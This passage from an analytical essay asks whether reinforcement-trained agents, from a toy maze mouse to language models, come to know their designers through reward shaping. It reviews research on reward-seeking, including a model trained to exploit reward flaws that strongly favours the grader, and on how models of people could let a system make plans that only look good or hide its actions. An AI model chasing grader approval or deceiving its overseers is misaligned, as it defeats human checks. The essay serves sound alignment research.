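2. Training writes some of this into the network.
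3. Whatever an observer can decode from a network is something the system has.
4. The system therefore has some knowledge of its designer.

A shaping term reflects something about its designer, often a belief about how the agent can learn the task rather than what the designer wants it to do. A designer who rewards the mouse for approaching the cheese doesn't value approaching for its own sake, and ignores that reward when judging the trained agent. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what someone ultimately prefers. Designers also copy terms from other people's code or let an automated search choose the terms' sizes, and such numbers reflect very little of anyone's opinion.

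Training gives the agent only part of the information in a shaping term. In theory, potential-based shaping does not change the choices of a fully trained policy, and a penalty changes them only in some situations. Training also uses the reward only as a number, without the designer's reason for choosing it.

The inference from a decodable trace to knowledge in the network is weaker still, because decoding also draws on what the decoder knows. A classifier can label a network as shaped only after a researcher has fitted it to dozens of other networks with known histories, and the network being labelled has no access to those. Similarly, a forester can use knowledge of how trees grow to infer a past drought from a tree's rings, but this doesn't show that the tree knows about the drought.

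### Four conditions

Suppose some squares in the maze are red, and the designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward each time the mouse steps on one. The red squares have no other effect on the mouse. By the end of training, the mouse walks around them. Whether it knows anything about its designer depends on which of four conditions counts as knowing.

| Condition | What it requires | The mouse trained with the penalty |
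|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The weights would differ if the designer had chosen differently | Met, since without the penalty the mouse would cut across red tiles |
| Decodability | An outsider can recover the choice from the network | Probably met, at least roughly |
| Use | The agent's own computation relies on the information | Met for "red tiles are costly" but not for "someone penalised red tiles" |
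| Inference | The agent can work out that someone designed its task | No reason to think so |

Decodability can be partial. Suppose a route of fifteen steps begins with a red tile and the mouse takes a seventeen-step route instead. Without the penalty, the routes would be worth 0.860 and 0.843, so an outsider can work out that the penalty is more than 0.017, but not whether it is 0.02 or 0.5.

Removing the direction that encodes red tiles from the activations could show that the mouse relies on it. But the mouse can avoid a red tile just by representing that it lies ahead and tending to turn away, without representing that a person set the penalty. Wichers's probes likewise decoded a game character's mood but nothing about the person who wrote the penalty.

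An outsider decodes that the designer included a penalty, while the mouse uses the information that red tiles are bad places to step. The argument that the mouse has knowledge of the designer treats these two pieces of information as the same.

### Penalised tiles and harmful tiles

Suppose that in a second maze, red tiles are hot plates that damage a robotic mouse. The reward subtracts the cost of repairs, which happens to be 0.5 per tile. Repairs are instant, and the damage neither slows the mouse nor shows in the picture it receives.

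The trained weights depend on three things:

θ_final = F(θ_0, k, E)

Here θ_0 is the starting weights, and k is the random numbers the training program draws. E describes how the environment responds to each action, including the next picture and the reward. F is the training procedure. If two mice start with the same weights and random numbers, they take the same first action, receive the same picture, and undergo the same update. This repeats at every later step, so the two networks end up identical.

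No probe or other test could determine which maze a network was trained in. The weights may reveal roughly how large the penalty for a red tile is, but they contain no information about why there is a penalty. Networks trained with different random seeds would differ, but only as two runs in the same maze would.

Real harm usually has other effects, which could leave different traces. Suppose each red tile instead has a 10% chance of destroying the mouse and ending the episode. Stepping on one then lowers the expected return by about 0.086 when the cheese is fifteen steps away and 0.099 when it is one step away, whereas a flat penalty lowers it by the same amount everywhere. An accurate critic would reflect this difference. That still would not show whether a person was responsible, because a designer could write a penalty or a termination rule with the same pattern.

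For an agent to conclude that someone had penalised red tiles, it would have to compare two explanations of its evidence E:

P(designed | E) / P(natural | E) = [P(E | designed) / P(E | natural)] × [P(designed) / P(natural)]

A fall in reward with no physical effect might well favour design. But to estimate the terms on the right-hand side, an agent needs to know what people tend to penalise and how physical harm usually works. The mouse learns neither from its training in the maze, and reward isn't one of its inputs.

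### Whether training makes an agent care about reward

Turner's essay gives a reason to doubt that even a much more capable agent would represent the designer's reward. Training favours whatever goes along with high reward, and many things do. In one of Turner's examples, the goal is the only red object in the environment, so selecting agents for reward selects them equally for reaching red objects. In the maze, a mouse that avoids red tiles earns as much as one that avoids penalties or tries to please its designer, so the rewards don't favour the more elaborate motives. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that optimise for it.

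Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should favour doing so. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to want the task itself early in training, while reward and task still coincide, and may then avoid situations where the two would differ. Lukas Finnveden finds this less plausible when reward always differs slightly from the task, as it does when people rate a model's answers.

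The dispute makes little difference for the red-tile mouse because the mouse has no concept of reward. Language models do have one, and Turner wrote that the essay had not analysed the effects of pretraining.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide evidence on language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader (the system that scores the model's answers) prefers one coding style, while users or the developer prefer the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy wrote in the first style:

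grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If the rates were 70% and 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. In another model, which Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards, the gap averaged 86 points, up from 33 before that training.

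This supports Christiano's prediction for language models, although the measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that pursues approval for some other purpose. It also shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. But the researchers supplied those beliefs through documents, so the models did not have to infer a grader's preferences from traces of past rewards in their own weights.

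### Treating a reward as evidence of intent

An agent could be built to make that kind of inference. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. They model the designer's choice as

P(r̃ | r*) ∝ exp(β V*(r̃))

Here r* is what the designer wants, and r̃ is the reward function the designer writes. V*(r̃) is how well an agent trained on r̃ does in the training environment, measured by r*. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks the best reward function.

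Applied to the mouse, the method shows how much one penalty could reveal. Suppose the designer either considers each step on a red tile a loss of 0.5 or doesn't mind red tiles, and can either write the penalty or leave it out. The mouse faces the same two routes as before and takes the better one under whichever reward it receives. By the designer's real standard, the results are

| | Penalty written | No penalty |
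|---|---|---|
| Designer minds red tiles | 0.843 | 0.360 |
| Designer doesn't mind | 0.843 | 0.860 |

With β = 10, a designer who minds writes the penalty 99% of the time, and one who doesn't mind still writes it 46% of the time, because a needless detour is only a small loss to them. If the two kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, seeing the penalty raises the probability that the designer minds to 0.68. With β = 100, it rises to 0.87. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how competent we assume the designer is.

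Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for maps of dirt and grass without considering lava, which made up 5% of the test maps. An agent that took the reward literally could walk into the lava. An agent using inverse reward design considered many reward functions that would have led to the same behaviour on the original maps. Some of these penalised lava, and the agent planned for the worst case, so it mostly avoided lava. The researchers acknowledge that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason.

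This agent comes much closer to meeting the inference condition than the mouse does, but only because the researchers built the idea of a designer into it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the method, lists what the agent must know in advance: the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each. The agent must also assume that the designer chose a reward that worked well in training. The original method also assumes that the agent knows the training environment and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy network trained on the penalty receives none of this information. The method shows what an agent could infer from a penalty if it already had a model of its designer, but not whether training could produce such a model.

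### Preferences in the state of the world

Information about people can also come from sources other than a reward function. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that infers a person's preferences from the state in which she left a room. In one example, a vase stands unbroken in the middle of a room where Alice has been walking about. She would probably have broken it if she hadn't cared about it, so the robot infers that she did and walks around the vase, even though its instructions don't mention it.

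The calculation adds up every course of action that could have led to the present state:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(earlier states and actions, s_0 | θ)

Here s_0 is the state the robot finds, and θ describes Alice's preferences. The robot looks for the preferences under which that state is most likely. To do this, it has to assume that Alice acted roughly rationally for a certain length of time. Shah and colleagues also gave it the rules of the environment and a hand-written list of features she might care about.

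The method can fail when these assumptions don't fit or the state contains too little evidence. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot inferred that she had almost no preference about it and broke it. In another room, one of two batteries was gone and a toy train was running. The robot could hardly tell whether Alice wanted the train to run or disliked batteries. If it assumed she had been acting for 100 steps, two apples in a basket suggested that she didn't much want apples.

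People may also benefit from things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which their method would not identify as something people want because humans didn't put it there. An agent in the maze could make the reverse mistake, attributing its avoidance of the hot tiles to someone's dislike of red when the tiles actually caused damage.

These results suggest that removing the shaping terms would not be enough to keep a system ignorant of people. Someone also chose the layout of the maze, the position of the cheese and the colour of the tiles. A system with suitable assumptions about people could treat all of these as evidence.

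### Why ignorance of people might be useful

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant explain why one might want a system without models of people. Suppose an advanced AI system designs a city's transport network, and people check the plan before building it. If the system models those people well, it may produce a plan that looks good to them without being good. If it models only transport, the plan's looking good is better evidence that it is good. Accurate models of people would also help a faulty system manipulate its users or hide what it was doing.

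Kumar and Garrabrant concede that such ignorance would be hard to achieve, partly because people's preferences are a natural source of information about what would be useful. They also point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and cite work by Shah and colleagues as an example of using such information.

They state one of their aims as low mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, which is closely related to leakage. By that measure, every decodable shaping term counts against a system. But the dangers they describe arise only if the system uses the information. A yes-or-no choice about a penalty reveals at most one bit, and knowing that red tiles are penalized would hardly help a system deceive anyone. A household robot trained with hundreds of penalties, for waking a baby or blocking a doorway, could contain far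 more information about people. Even then, it would need a way to connect those separate habits to the people whose preferences they reflect.

### Language models that describe their own training

A maze agent can't answer questions about its designer, so the nearest evidence on the inference condition comes from language models. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to behave in a certain way could sometimes describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a conversation until the user said a particular word.

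The models' answers fitted their training 100% of the time for gambles, 85% for code, and 56% or 66% for the conversation game, depending on the word. Adding a single fixed vector to an untrained model's activations worked about as well, scoring 100%, 87%, and 61% or 66%. A fixed vector contains no record of any training example. It may push the model towards risk in general, which would affect both its choices and the word it uses to describe itself.

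The questions also supplied part of what an agent would have to infer. One stated that the model's developers had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked which way. A correct answer shows that the model can describe its tendency, but the question had already supplied the idea that someone created the tendency.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested how such descriptions change with further training. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round than before it or after the second. Their self-ratings therefore changed with their behaviour, but a rating of harmfulness doesn't identify what the developers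 rewarded or why.

In the experiment closest to the red-tile maze, Agarwal (2026, *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*) trained a small language model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. In one version, the reward was the share of these five ingredients that a recipe left out, and the prompts never mentioned a ban. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to 92%. Agarwal then asked the model to name ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. On average, it named 0.07 of the five, compared with 0.48 before training.

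Training apparently made the model avoid the words themselves. When asked what a professional chef would use, it included at least one of the five ingredients in 93% of its answers before training and 14% afterwards. The reward penalized any mention of butter, so the model learned something closer to "don't write butter" than to "I am not supposed to use butter".

Agarwal also fitted probes to predict which of the five ingredients a recipe would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing each ingredient's usual outcome. The small gain may come from recognising the dish, since a Scandinavian salmon recipe is unlikely to contain soy sauce with or without a ban. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. The model could therefore predict much of its own behaviour, though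 it failed to list the rules that had shaped it. These findings come from one model and one kind of task, and the probe results come from a single training run.

Even an accurate self-description may not come from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or exploit flaws in a test. On average, the predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the models' behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its predictions about capable AI agents in general (0.28) and with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). A model that described its designer correctly might likewise be drawing on what it had read about AI developers.

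Models seem to report on their internal states under some conditions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models showed a limited ability to report concepts inserted into their activations, but it warns that models often make up such claims. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found less evidence of such reporting. Its experiments inserted a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and remained decodable where the model formed its answer. Only one test produced more reports of pain than matched controls did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore use a decodable state without reporting it, even when asked.

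A maze agent that could talk might still be wrong about why it was trained to avoid red tiles. Suppose two identical language models learned to avoid them, one from an arbitrary penalty and the other from a penalty for real damage, with the same observations, rewards and random numbers throughout training. Their weights would be identical, so they would explain their behavior in the same way if asked the same question with the same random numbers. If they said their designer disliked red, at least the model trained on real damage would be wrong.
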